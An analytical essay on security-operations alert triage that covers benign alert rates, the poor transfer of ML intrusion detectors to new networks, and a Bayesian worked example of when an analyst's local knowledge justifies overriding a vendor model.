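The GUIDE dataset has since gained new labels from experts, who ranked 9,980 incidents by how urgently an analyst should look at them (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, 2026). The experts did not publish new verdicts on whether the customers' grades were right. The paper describes GUIDE as a fixed snapshot from an earlier generation of products and detectors.

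The highest figure comes from Arctic Wolf, a company that monitors other organizations' networks. In its *2025 Security Operations Report* (2025), the company says it suppressed 71% of 8.6 million alerts as benign or expected activity between May 2024 and April 2025. It did so by applying "customer context and threat intelligence", so the 71% reflects both local knowledge and general knowledge about attackers that any customer could use. The report doesn't give a separate figure for each. It also calls the same alerts false positives, so it doesn't separate false alarms from benign triggers.

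Arctic Wolf turned the other 2.5 million alerts into tickets and drew on customers' knowledge again to resolve them. The average ticket needed only one reply from the customer to close, and in many of those replies the customer presumably confirmed that the activity was their own. The 71% excludes these alerts, so it may understate how many alerts had a legitimate local cause. But it may also include intrusions that the company suppressed by mistake.

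Two AI-based detectors have more recent records, and most alerts were not benign triggers in either record. *ADR* (2026) describes a system for monitoring companies' AI agents. Analysts labeled 34% of the alerts it sent them as true positives, 17% as accurate but non-malicious, and the remaining 49% as false positives. The company's own security testers had caused most of the 17%. Most of the false positives came from long, complicated but harmless sessions, such as an agent working through a large body of code. Knowing the testers' schedule would have helped with the 17%, but the detector's trouble with complex sessions was the larger problem.

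*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that 80.1% of the 1,088 customer-graded alerts from a detector Microsoft built with generative AI were true positives. The false positives included ordinary administrative work that looked like an attack in progress. Customers graded only a small and uneven selection of alerts, so the true rate may differ. But if it is near 80%, an analyst used to noisy rules who assumed a harmless local cause out of habit would usually be wrong.

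### Labels made by the people whose judgment is in question

Suppose an intruder runs a script at 2 a.m., and an analyst mistakes it for the nightly backup and closes the alert as benign. Because the alert is recorded as benign, the mistake is left out of the count of errors and adds to the apparent evidence that such alerts are harmless. The next analyst who consults the records will find slightly more support for making the same mistake.

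This circularity affects GUIDE and the Arctic Wolf figure most directly, because their labels largely record what analysts or customers decided. The Illinois data are less affected, because the SOC learned of some intrusions without its alerts. Of the 11 known attacks between 2018 and 2022, Zeek detected seven, account holders noticed two, and other people or tools found the remaining two. But an intrusion that nobody discovered has no forensic report, and its alerts may well be counted among the benign triggers.

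Readers cannot detect such mistakes from the overall benign share. If the SOC had missed half of all intrusion alerts, Yang and colleagues would have wrongly counted 1,114 of them as benign, the same number the SOC knew about. Correcting that error would lower the benign share only from 48.91% to 48.90%.

A model trained on analysts' grades has the same weakness. Freitas and Gharib trained Microsoft's grading model on customers' past decisions, then tested it on other decisions by the same customers. If customers habitually dismissed one kind of intrusion, the model would learn to dismiss it too, and the test would count this as a success. Even measured against those grades, the model gave a harmless label to 220 of the 1,149 test incidents that customers had graded as true positives, or 19%. Freitas and Gharib call this error rare, at 2.4%, but that figure is a share of all incidents.

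Analysts also use "benign" to mean different things. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports seven tickets that an AI assistant called malicious in its draft verdicts but analysts at a SOC closed as benign. The assistant was clearly wrong about one of them. The alert included a link to a known malware sample as background, and the assistant wrote as though that malware was on the machine. The paper describes the other six as judgment calls. Analysts closed some of these as benign because the security system had already blocked the traffic. Blocked traffic can still be a failed attack, so the "benign" label on those tickets isn't evidence of legitimate local activity.

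Sometimes an alert record gives too little detail for a reader to check the stated reason. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) includes an automated critique of a SOC's report on an alert about oddly constructed characters in network traffic. The SOC had called the alert a false positive because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes". According to the critique, the report never explained how legitimate business traffic would produce those characters. The SOC may have been right, but a later reader can't tell whether it checked its explanation or was rationalizing, and a dataset would label the alert a false positive either way.

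Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that fully combines analysts' decisions with details of their investigations and long-term context. They recommend recording how long each decision took and which searches the analyst ran. Researchers could then at least distinguish dismissals that followed a log search from those made in ten seconds.

Researchers can also create activity whose cause they already know. *SIR-Bench* (2026) uses simulated activity to test an AI investigator, which recognized 97.1% of the real attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of the harmless cases. The paper gives a rough estimate, based on operational data, that experienced analysts typically recognize 85–90% of real attacks when they are short of time and information, but the analysts did not take the same test. If the estimate is about right, these analysts dismiss at least one in ten of the real attacks they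 review, and those attacks would enter the records as harmless.

Someone could also investigate the alerts that a SOC normally ignores. The security company Intezer, in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, estimates from its own investigations that a typical organization with 450,000 alerts a year leaves about 50 real threats uninvestigated. Intezer sells a product that investigates every alert, so it has an interest in a high number. The estimate also concerns alerts that nobody had time for, not alerts that an analyst explained away. The same method would work well for dismissed alerts if investigators reopened a random sample without seeing the original analyst's reason.

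### Why a high share does not settle one alert

An analyst who dismissed all 14.4 million Illinois alerts would have been right about 99.99% of the time, excluding the unexplained ones, but would have missed every known attack. The 1,114 alerts from true intrusions came from three incidents. The hacked database server and its attacker accounted for 1,101 of them. Another 12 came from someone misusing an open port to flood other networks with traffic. The last came from an internal account that someone was using to mine Bitcoin. That alert was one of 24,921 that day, and it was the SOC's only chance to notice the mining through Zeek.

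An overall share also hides large differences between types of alert. Arctic Wolf suppressed 95% of its alerts for DCSync, in which the servers that manage a company's accounts copy data to each other. It escalated 98% of its alerts for users added to security groups, which can give an account more power. Administrators routinely do both. An analyst who applied the company's 71% average to a group-addition alert would be badly misled.

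Even knowing how often a particular type of alert is legitimate is not enough to judge a single alert. Intruders also use DCSync to steal passwords and other account data. The same report describes a December 2024 campaign in which attackers broke in through Fortinet firewalls and then did this. DCSync alerts were still nearly always legitimate that month, but an analyst could not use that fact to tell the attackers' alerts from the administrators'. The analyst would have to find out which machine requested the data and whether it was one of the servers that normally do so.

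The surrounding alerts can help as well. Yang and colleagues scored how rare the combination of alerts was for each machine and day, and all three incidents were far from the norm. Three cases are too few to build a detector on, but they suggest that an analyst should ask how often similar alerts on similar machines have had a harmless cause, which the center-wide figure of 48.91% doesn't measure.

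That figure is even less useful for judging a vendor model, because the Illinois alerts came from rules. A model's decision to flag a script as malicious already reflects some of the evidence for and against an attack. Depending on how well the model uses that evidence, far fewer of its alerts could have innocent local explanations, as Microsoft's 80.1% suggests, or its alerts could be mostly mistakes, as at the company that used ADR. A SOC needs a count for the particular detector on its own network, and someone other than the original analyst needs to check at least some of the dismissals.

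## How detection models perform outside the networks they were trained on

Machine-learning detectors usually perform worse on networks and computers unlike those in their training data, and in published tests the drop is often severe. An analyst therefore has some reason to suspect that a vendor model misjudges the local network. But the models in these tests missed attacks as well as raising false alarms. Most of them were also small research models, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how any particular commercial product will perform.

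### A tool that is rare in one place and routine in another

Suppose a vendor trains a model on records from thousands of companies. A remote-administration tool, which lets someone control a computer from afar, appears in those records 1,000 times, and intruders were using it in 900 of those cases. The model learns that the tool is a strong sign of an attack, which is correct for that data. The vendor then sells the model to a company whose help desk uses the tool every day to fix employees' laptops. The model flags this use daily, and nearly every alert is wrong.

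This is distribution shift, in which the data a model is used on differ systematically from the data it was trained on. The alerts are wrong because people at this company nearly always use the tool for legitimate reasons. The tool is also more common here, but that alone would not make the alerts wrong. If nine in ten uses were still hostile, it would still be right to flag them.

Distribution shift can also hide attacks. If most of the vendor's customers used a tool daily, the model would learn to treat it as harmless. It could then miss an intruder who brought the tool into a company that had never installed it.

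Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that the variety of normal traffic makes intrusion detection unusually hard for machine learning. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of research datasets, still lists this problem among the field's difficulties, because an anomaly on one network can be benign on another.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports the causes of false positives in a model that scores activity on Amazon's cloud service. Authorized travel caused about 38% of them, automated software deployment 31%, and administrators' after-hours maintenance 21%. Giving the system information about all three reduced the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 4.1%. Because the three causes accounted for about 90% of the false positives, the information eliminated fewer than half of those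 it could have prevented. It also creates a risk, because an intruder using a stolen administrator account during a declared maintenance period would be treated as leniently as the real administrator.

### From the sandbox to real computers

Behavioral malware detectors classify a program by what it does, such as which files it creates. Researchers usually train them on traces (recordings of programs' actions) from a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious programs safely. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such detectors also work on real users' computers.

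Kaya and colleagues' real-world traces came from a security vendor's Windows customers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj and colleagues, 2021) had first used these data to study how the same program behaves differently on different machines. Kaya and colleagues used about a million traces from 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs, all hard cases that the vendor's earlier checks had failed to classify. For comparison, they collected sandbox traces of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs. They trained three kinds of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones.

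The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless programs in the test, then measured how much malware it caught. The table gives the best results.

| Training traces | Test traces | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | About 17% |
| Real computers | Real computers | About 49% |

Changes to the training method raised the two lower figures only to 22% and 52%.

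Suppose a detector trained in a sandbox examines 100 malicious and 10,000 harmless programs. In the sandbox, it would raise 95 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so about half of its alerts would be correct. On real computers, it would still raise 100 false alerts but only 17 correct ones, so about one alert in seven would be correct. It would also miss 83 malicious programs instead of five.

Much of the loss came from malware that was harder to detect. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware in the sandbox test to match the mix on real computers, detection fell from 93% to 63%, although the traces still came from the same sandbox. A detector that only receives cases that earlier checks left unresolved would miss more malware for the same reason, even in a familiar environment.

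The detectors also learned misleading patterns from the sandboxes themselves. In one sandbox, a file named after the music program Spotify appeared in the traces of 3% of the training programs, all of them malicious. The file apparently came from how someone had set up the sandbox. On real computers, none of the programs with that file was malicious. Some malware also stops early when it detects a sandbox, so the detectors learned to associate very short traces with malware, a pattern that did not hold on real computers.

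Training on data from real computers removed only some of these errors. Updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, made up nearly 8% of the harmless test programs. A detector trained this way gave them an average malware score of 37%, about two and a half times the average for harmless programs. An analyst who recognized the update would be right to doubt the alert. But the same update goes to every customer, so the vendor could fix this mistake without local knowledge.

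Kaya and colleagues also tested filters that withheld a verdict on programs unlike those the detector was trained on. A filter that set aside 10% of traces from the original sandbox set aside 53% of the malicious traces from real computers and 39% of the harmless ones. A stricter filter set aside two-thirds of the malware, and the detector caught only about 26% of the remaining malware. A program's being unlike the training data is therefore weak evidence for or against its being harmful.

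### From one network to another

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on traffic from a testbed of industrial and other internet-connected devices, then tested them without retraining on two datasets from other device networks, Gotham and WUSTL. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the model flags) into a score with a maximum of 1. F1 was about 0.97 on the original network, 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham, and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL.

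Attacks made up 10.6% of the Gotham traffic, and 10.7% of the decision tree's alerts were real, so flagging traffic at random would have been about as precise. The other three models did somewhat better, with precision of 12% to 18%. On WUSTL, where attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic, all four models had precision between 5.0% and 7.2%, slightly worse than random. The decision tree caught 98% of the WUSTL attacks, but only by flagging nearly all the traffic.

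The models relied mainly on broad categories of port, the numbered channel through which traffic reaches a program. For the decision tree, the most influential sign of an attack was that the traffic had no destination port. In the training data, 40.5% of attack traffic had none, compared with less than 0.5% on either new network. Some of the performance drop on WUSTL may also come from missing data, because its records lacked four of the 16 features and the researchers filled them with zeros.

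Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, found a similar drop with two other datasets. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was 95% and 99.8% accurate when trained and tested on the same dataset, but below 40% accurate when trained on either dataset and tested on the other. Logistic regression, a simpler model, was 78% accurate in one direction, but its other scores imply that it labelled nearly every record an attack, in a dataset where about 78% of the records were attacks. The models also had only seven features in the cross-dataset tests and many more in the others, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of changing networks.

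In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti kept each detector's harmless traffic the same and brought in attacks from other networks. The false-positive rate therefore could not change, and any loss in performance had to appear as missed attacks. The detectors missed most of the imported attacks, but some of what a model learns about attackers does carry over. One detector, for example, recognized attacks by botnets (groups of hijacked machines) with an F1 of 0.82, although its training data contained none.

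The test closest to a SOC's work uses real alerts. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) trained two anomaly detectors on alerts from an Indonesian telecom company and applied them to 237,783 events from a government health agency. They measured how well each detector ranked threats above harmless events, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores fell from 0.71 and 0.77 to about 0.47 for both. Threats made up 61% and 63% of the events that the detectors ranked highest, compared with 66% of all the agency's events.

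Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute the failure to mismatched data fields. At the telecom company, one field, which classified each alert, separated threats from harmless events almost perfectly by itself. The agency's SIEM did not export that field, so the researchers used the SIEM's severity score instead. An analyst at the agency who learned of this substitution would have good reason to distrust the detectors, but could not have discovered it from knowing the agency's backup schedule or who its administrators are.

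These tests usually change several things at once. For example, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) is demanding because its two datasets come from different institutions, years and network configurations. But a drop in performance could come from newer attacks or different recording tools as easily as from different habits among legitimate users. None of the cross-network tests above changed only the legitimate users' routines, as the help-desk example does. They therefore support the claim that models transfer badly more strongly than the claim that unfamiliar local routines are the reason.

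### What a vendor learns from many customers

A vendor can recognize an attack that is new to one customer if it has already hit another. Ongun, Boboila and colleagues (2022) measured this advantage in *CELEST*, using web traffic from two universities. They compared detectors trained at one university with a shared detector that learned from both without either university handing over its logs. They added a different kind of recorded malware traffic to each university's training logs, then tested the detectors at each university on the kind missing from its own training logs.

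Each detector's score combines precision and recall across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. On data-stealing malware that was new to one university, the local detector scored 0.26 and the shared detector 0.75. The difference was much smaller, 0.88 for the local detector and 0.93 for the shared one, when the new malware resembled a kind that the local detector had been trained on.

Even the shared detector would have needed people to check its alerts. To catch 90% of the data-stealing malware at that university, it had to flag about 1% of harmless requests. The filtered logs held between 1,900 and 31,000 requests per half hour, so it would have raised roughly 19 to 310 false alarms in that time.

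The advantage also depended on someone having recognized the attack. When neither university had labeled the malware, the shared detector scored between 0.06 and 0.22. It improved greatly after the researchers simulated an investigation of the most suspicious traffic and added the resulting labels. If a customer dismisses a new attack as normal local activity, neither that customer nor the others benefit from a label for it.

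Microsoft's generative-AI detector provides some evidence from a commercial product. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* reports that it runs at tens of thousands of organizations and raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Its precision was 80.1%, based on grades from 208 of those organizations, far from the near-random results of some research models. But Microsoft does not separate the benefit of seeing many customers from that of the rest of the system, which also searches each customer's own records and uses signals about what is normal there.

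Products can also adapt to a customer, as Palo Alto Networks' 30-day training period suggests, though there is less evidence on how much this helps. Freitas and colleagues describe a Microsoft feature that would let each customer raise or lower the weight of particular signs, by at most a factor of two, when the product ranks incidents. Microsoft had built and tested the feature but not turned it on for customers.

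Local data has helped some research models much more than others. Hakim and colleagues gave their four models labeled examples from Gotham. The decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but only after 14,805 examples. Another model reached 0.59 with 2,961 examples, then fell to 0.43 with more. A third barely improved, and the fourth did not improve at all. Kaya and colleagues found that when very few traces from real computers were available, a sandbox-trained detector adapted with them caught 3 to 5 percentage points more malware than a new one trained from scratch. Outside training can therefore still be useful in a new environment, even when the resulting model performs badly there.

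A vendor can also withhold verdicts that are likely to be wrong. Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues, who released the GUIDE dataset, set Microsoft's grading model to make recommendations only when they were expected to match customers' own grades 90% of the time. The model then made recommendations for 41% of incidents.

### How far research models stand in for commercial ones

The research models are much simpler than most commercial products. The largest of Hakim and colleagues' models was 7.9 kilobytes, and all four used only 16 features. A vendor can train on data from its customers' computers and keep updating the model. Kaya and colleagues had real-computer traces from only about 500 malicious programs to train on. Detection rose from 35% to 46% when they used all of their data instead of a quarter of it, so a vendor with more data would probably do better, although Kaya and colleagues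 doubt that more data would raise detection to the sandbox figure.

Commercial products also don't rely on a single detector. Kaya and colleagues give the example of a product whose early checks catch 95% of malware and whose behavioral detector catches 80% of the rest, for a total of 99%. The 17% in their test is therefore not an estimate of how much malware a whole product would catch.

Commercial products have this problem too. All the malicious programs in Kaya and colleagues' real-world data had got past a commercial vendor's defenses and infected customers' computers. Some commercial models, such as Elastic's ProblemChild, also learn partly from staged attacks, so the sandbox results are more relevant to them. When Microsoft's researchers hid the alerts for one stage of an attack in ten complex incidents, their detector recovered about two-thirds of the hidden activity. Research models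 are better evidence of why detectors fail in new places than of how often a particular product fails there.

### What poor transfer means for one alert

An analyst at the company whose help desk uses the remote-administration tool might close an alert because the vendor never trained its model on a network like this one. That is a reason to give the model's verdicts less weight in general, but it applies equally to an alert about an intruder using the same tool. To tell an intruder from the help desk, the analyst needs a fact about this particular session, such as which help-desk employee opened it and for which request.

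In the earlier example with 10,100 programs, an analyst who for this reason dismissed all the sandbox-trained detector's alerts on real computers would also dismiss its 17 correct detections.

Dismissing alerts also does not help analysts find the 83 malicious programs that the detector missed. A detector can miss new types of attack even on the network it was trained on. The detection system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found 113 of 128 attacks of the types its developers had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. Correctly dismissing every false alarm from that system would not reveal the 67 attacks of other types that it missed.

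A SOC that has reason to think its model transfers badly should look harder for attacks that raised no alert. Local knowledge can help with this too, as when knowing a subnet's history helped the operations manager in Sundaramurthy and colleagues' fieldwork.

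## When a local fact justifies overriding a model

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a situation in which almost anyone would override a formula. Suppose a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and interests to calculate a 90% probability that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction, because the formula, however good, had no information about the leg.

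Meehl generally favored formulas. His 1954 review of about 20 studies found statistical predictions more accurate than human ones in almost every case, according to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). But he used the broken leg as an example of when a person should override the formula.

An analyst who overrides a vendor model because of a local fact is claiming to have found a broken leg. The argument has four premises:

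1. The model did not have the fact.
2. The fact is true today.
3. The fact applies to this event, and not only to events of the same type.
4. The fact is much likelier to hold if the event is harmless than if it is an intrusion.

The broken leg easily meets all four conditions. The formula used no medical records, a doctor saw the fracture this morning, the fact concerns the professor in question, and people who have just broken a leg hardly ever go to the cinema. The claim "We run scripts like this" about the encoded PowerShell command at 2 a.m. could fail any of the four.

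### Whether the model already had the fact

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call a fact of this kind "overruling evidence", meaning information outside the model's inputs that would change the decision by moving the probability across the threshold for acting. One of their examples is a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and handwritten notes. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the accuser knew, but the drafts are still a good reason to withdraw it. Likewise, an analyst with a good local fact doesn't need to show that the vendor model is poor to justify overriding it.

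Showing that a model is poor isn't enough to justify overriding it in a particular case. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common methods of explaining a model's decisions can show at most that it errs somewhere among similar cases. That doesn't show that it erred in this one, and neither does evidence that models lose accuracy on unfamiliar networks.

Their case for overruling evidence rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should take account of all the available evidence. They prove that using an extra fact cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker has the correct probabilities both with and without it. An analyst working from memory won't have those probabilities and can easily count a fact twice. For example, "It runs every night" adds little if the detector has already learned the server's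 routine.

A SOC can test whether its analysts have useful information that the model lacks. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether people's judgments still help predict outcomes among cases with the same model inputs. If analysts can tell intrusions from harmless events among such alerts, they are using information the model doesn't have. The SOC would need to establish what caused each alert without relying on the analysts' verdicts, because otherwise it would only be comparing their judgments with their own conclusions.

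Sometimes the model had information about the relevant fact, but that information was wrong. For example, an inventory error may have led the product to treat a database server as an employee's laptop. Freiesleben and colleagues count incorrect inputs as a separate ground for contesting a decision, and recommend letting people run the model again with other inputs. If the product allows this, rerunning the model with the correct input is better than guessing how much the error mattered.

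### Whether the fact is current and covers this event

Suppose the database team did run a backup script on this server, but moved to another product in the spring. An analyst who remembers the script knows something that was true last year but no longer is. The script's account may also still work. CISA (2024), in its guidance on intruders who live off the land, warns that attackers target accounts used by automated services because these often have unnecessary privileges and lack multifactor authentication. An intruder could therefore use the old account, and analysts could mistake the activity for the retired backup job.

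An analyst can quickly check whether the fact is still true by comparing tonight's run with earlier ones. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* describes interviews with 15 practitioners from eight organizations about what makes a good report on an alert. One said that reports often left out what readers most wanted to know, which was "what has changed compared to the past". For the PowerShell command, the analyst would check whether the decoded script, the account and the destination are the same as last week.

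The local fact also has to cover the specific activity that the model flagged. CISA recommends defining the behavior of automated tools by time of day, source and destination machines, and the accounts involved. Instead of "We run a backup at night," the description would be something like "The backup starts between 1:55 and 2:10 on this server, under this account, and copies to this storage machine." A copy sent to a different machine at 2:04 would fit the first description but not the second.

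A local fact can also explain only part of an alert. Approval for a backup covers compressing a database folder and copying it to storage. If the same PowerShell session also created a new user account, the analyst still has to explain the account.

### Intruders who use approved tools because they are approved

Unlike the broken leg in the familiar example of overriding a formula, an event in a SOC may have been caused by someone trying to make it look routine. CISA (2023) and its partners described Chinese state-sponsored intruders who did this with built-in network administration tools. The more a company relies on PowerShell, the more readily its analysts will explain a PowerShell alert as legitimate, which makes PowerShell more useful to an intruder trying to blend in.

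The same problem affects technical checks. A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing the file almost always changes the hash. In its 2024 guidance, CISA warns that trusted hashes and digital signatures on administrative tools can mislead defenders into thinking the tools are safe for all users. If PowerShell's hash matches Microsoft's, that shows only that the program is the real PowerShell, which an intruder would probably use too. It is much more useful to compare the decoded script's hash with that of the version the database team approved, because an intruder who rewrites the script will change its hash. But if the approved script accepts a destination as an option, an intruder could supply a different destination without changing the script, so the analyst also has to compare the full command line.

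Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the person contesting a decision and the decision maker both want the correct answer. They leave open who should supply the evidence when the two are adversaries. In a SOC, the evidence has to come from a source the intruder is unlikely to control. A change record should be older than the alert, and someone other than the account's owner should have approved it. To confirm that an administrator ran a script, the analyst can call the number in the staff directory rather than send a chat message, which an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account could answer. "What did you run last night?" is a better question than "Was that your backup?", to which a busy person may say yes without thinking. CISA recommends keeping central copies of logs in a form nobody can alter, because some intruders clear or modify the records on the machines they enter.

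These checks mostly guard against outsiders. If the administrator is stealing the database, the change record may be real, and the person on the phone will be the real administrator. The analyst would then need evidence from someone else, such as the owner of the data.

Analysts also dismiss alerts because they searched for other signs of an attack and found none. An empty search is good evidence only if an intrusion would probably have left a record in the place searched. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario to AI agents using five investigation methods. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The study tested AI agents, but a human analyst in a hurry could easily make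 the same mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a SOC receives 200,000 alerts like the one for the 2 a.m. script, and that one in 200, or 1,000, are intrusions. The other 199,000 are harmless. Such a low share of intrusions would not be surprising. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that because intrusions are rare among all events, a detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate before most of its alerts are real.

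The example starts from the share of *flagged* events that are intrusions, so it already accounts for the model's alert. An analyst who started from the much lower share of intrusions among all events would be ignoring that alert.

Suppose "We run scripts like this" is true in 90% of harmless cases and 60% of intrusions, because many intruders imitate the company's habits. Now suppose the analyst instead checks whether the decoded script's hash matches the approved version, whether a change record covers the job, and whether the administrator confirms it through a separate channel. All three are true in 90% of harmless cases and 1% of intrusions.

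| What the analyst learns | Harmless events | Intrusions | Risk of intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the alert | 199,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| "We run scripts like this" is true | 179,100 | 600 | 0.33% |
| All three checks succeed | 179,100 | 10 | 0.006% |
| At least one check fails | 19,900 | 990 | 4.7% |

Each risk is the number of intrusions in the row divided by all the events in the row. The same calculation works for any numbers. If *p* is the risk before the analyst learns the fact, *a* is the probability of the fact in an intrusion and *b* is its probability in a harmless case, then

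new risk = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Both explanations fit the same number of harmless events, but one also fits more intrusions than the other. An analyst who asks only whether an explanation is plausible will not notice this difference.

Whether 0.33% is low enough depends on the costs. Suppose an investigation costs 50 and always finds any intrusion, while a missed intrusion costs 100,000. Investigating is then worthwhile when the risk is above 0.05% (50 divided by 100,000). Dismissing an alert because "We run scripts like this" has an expected cost of about 334, far more than the 50 for investigating, so that explanation alone doesn't justify closing the alert. After the three checks succeed, the expected cost of dismissal is less than 6, and closing the alert is justified.

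To lower the probability of an intrusion from 0.5% to below 0.05%, a fact has to be about ten times as likely in harmless cases as in intrusions. "We run scripts like this" is one and a half times as likely, and the combined results of the three checks are 90 times as likely.

### Which of the numbers matter most

The 1% is the most important of the invented figures and the hardest to estimate. An analyst might assume that an intruder could pass each of the three checks 20% of the time, and multiply to get 0.8%. That is valid only if the checks are independent. An intruder who controls the administrator's account might be able to copy the approved script, file a change record and answer the confirmation message. Intruders might then pass all three checks nearly 20% of the time. At 20%, the remaining risk is 0.11%, and the analyst should investigate. With the other figures unchanged, dismissal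 is justified only if intruders pass all three checks less than about 9% of the time. Confirming by phone is useful because controlling the account doesn't help an intruder pass that check.

Kahneman and Klein similarly argue that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is. Three records from one stolen account will fit together very well, even though all three may be unreliable.

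The 90% pass rate for harmless scripts matters less, because poor records mainly waste the SOC's time. If poor records meant that only half of the company's harmless scripts passed all three checks, an alert that passed would still have a risk of only about 0.01%. But about 100,000 alerts would fail, instead of about 21,000, and each would need an investigation.

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a missed intrusion. If that cost were only 10,000, the threshold would be 0.5%, and "We run scripts like this" would be a good enough reason to dismiss the alert. The same explanation could therefore justify dismissing an alert on a spare test machine but not on a customer database. The 100,000 figure also assumes that this alert is the SOC's only chance to notice the intrusion, as with the Bitcoin mining at the Illinois center. If later alerts would probably expose the intruder, dismissing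 this one is less serious.

The starting risk matters too, and it can differ greatly between a noisy rule and a vendor model. For the generative-AI detector described earlier, Microsoft's customers graded about 80% of a sample of alerts as true positives. If the starting risk really were 80%, the three checks would reduce it only to about 4.3%, which is far above the threshold. An analyst should therefore still investigate this detector's alert after the same checks that would make it safe to dismiss a noisy rule's alert.

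### Why people find too many broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed research comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, including studies in which clinicians saw the formula's prediction and could override it. They concluded that clinicians identified too many exceptions, and so were wrong more often than right when they overrode the formula. They suggested that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it less often, but noted that nobody had studied this adequately.

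Local facts that justify overriding a model are rare, but almost every case has something unusual about it. An analyst who knows a network well can think of a local explanation for nearly any alert, because servers have histories and departments have odd habits. Local knowledge therefore makes it easier to find valid reasons to override the model, but also easier to find invalid ones that seem convincing.

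Experienced analysts might learn to tell the difference. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often very good. They agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and people must have enough practice, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn them. They describe nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a serious infection before blood tests came back positive. The infant's condition and later tests would soon show the nurse whether the suspicion was right.

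A SOC only partly meets the first condition. Backups follow schedules that analysts can learn. But an intruder who copies those schedules makes the cues less reliable, which a newborn's infection doesn't do.

Analysts get much worse feedback on dismissed alerts, since they seldom hear about the intrusions they wrongly dismissed. In the worked example, an analyst who closed 1,000 alerts because "We run scripts like this" would be wrong in about three cases, but could easily remember having made no mistakes.

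Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which feedback is misleading. They repeat the example of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. An analyst who dismisses an alert doesn't cause an intrusion, but the SOC's records then count the alert as benign, which can seem to confirm the dismissal. If the SOC also uses its dismissals to tune the detector, similar alerts may stop appearing. Ndichu and colleagues found that the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to feed such outcomes back without risking blind spots that attackers control.

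Skill at one part of a job may not carry over to another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Analysts see thousands of backups and perhaps never see an intruder pretending to run one, so they may well be experts at recognizing backups but have had little chance to learn to recognize imitations. Kahneman and Klein did not study SOC analysts, so this is an inference from their general conditions for expertise. The SOC could supply some of the missing feedback by reopening a random sample of dismissed alerts and telling each analyst the result.

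### A test for rationalization

An explanation is a rationalization if nothing the analyst could find would change the decision. The analyst can test for this before making any checks by stating what result would lead them to reject the explanation. For the backup, that might be "If the script differs from the approved version, or the database team didn't run it, I'll escalate." The analyst then checks both.

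Suppose another analyst also thinks the script is the backup. The hash doesn't match, so someone must have updated the script. There is no change record, but that team never files them. The administrator doesn't recognize the job, so a colleague probably set it up. Each of these explanations is plausible and may be true. But the analyst has found an excuse for every failed check, and would have closed the alert whatever the checks showed.

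Before the checks, the risk is 0.5%. Afterward it is 0.006% for the alerts that pass and 4.7% for those that fail, and the average across all 200,000 alerts is still 0.5%. Because the average stays the same, a check that lowers the risk when it passes must raise it when it fails. An analyst who is reassured by a matching hash but unconcerned by a mismatch is therefore inconsistent. If the analyst closes the alert either way, the SOC misses all 1,000 intrusions, however careful the checks were.

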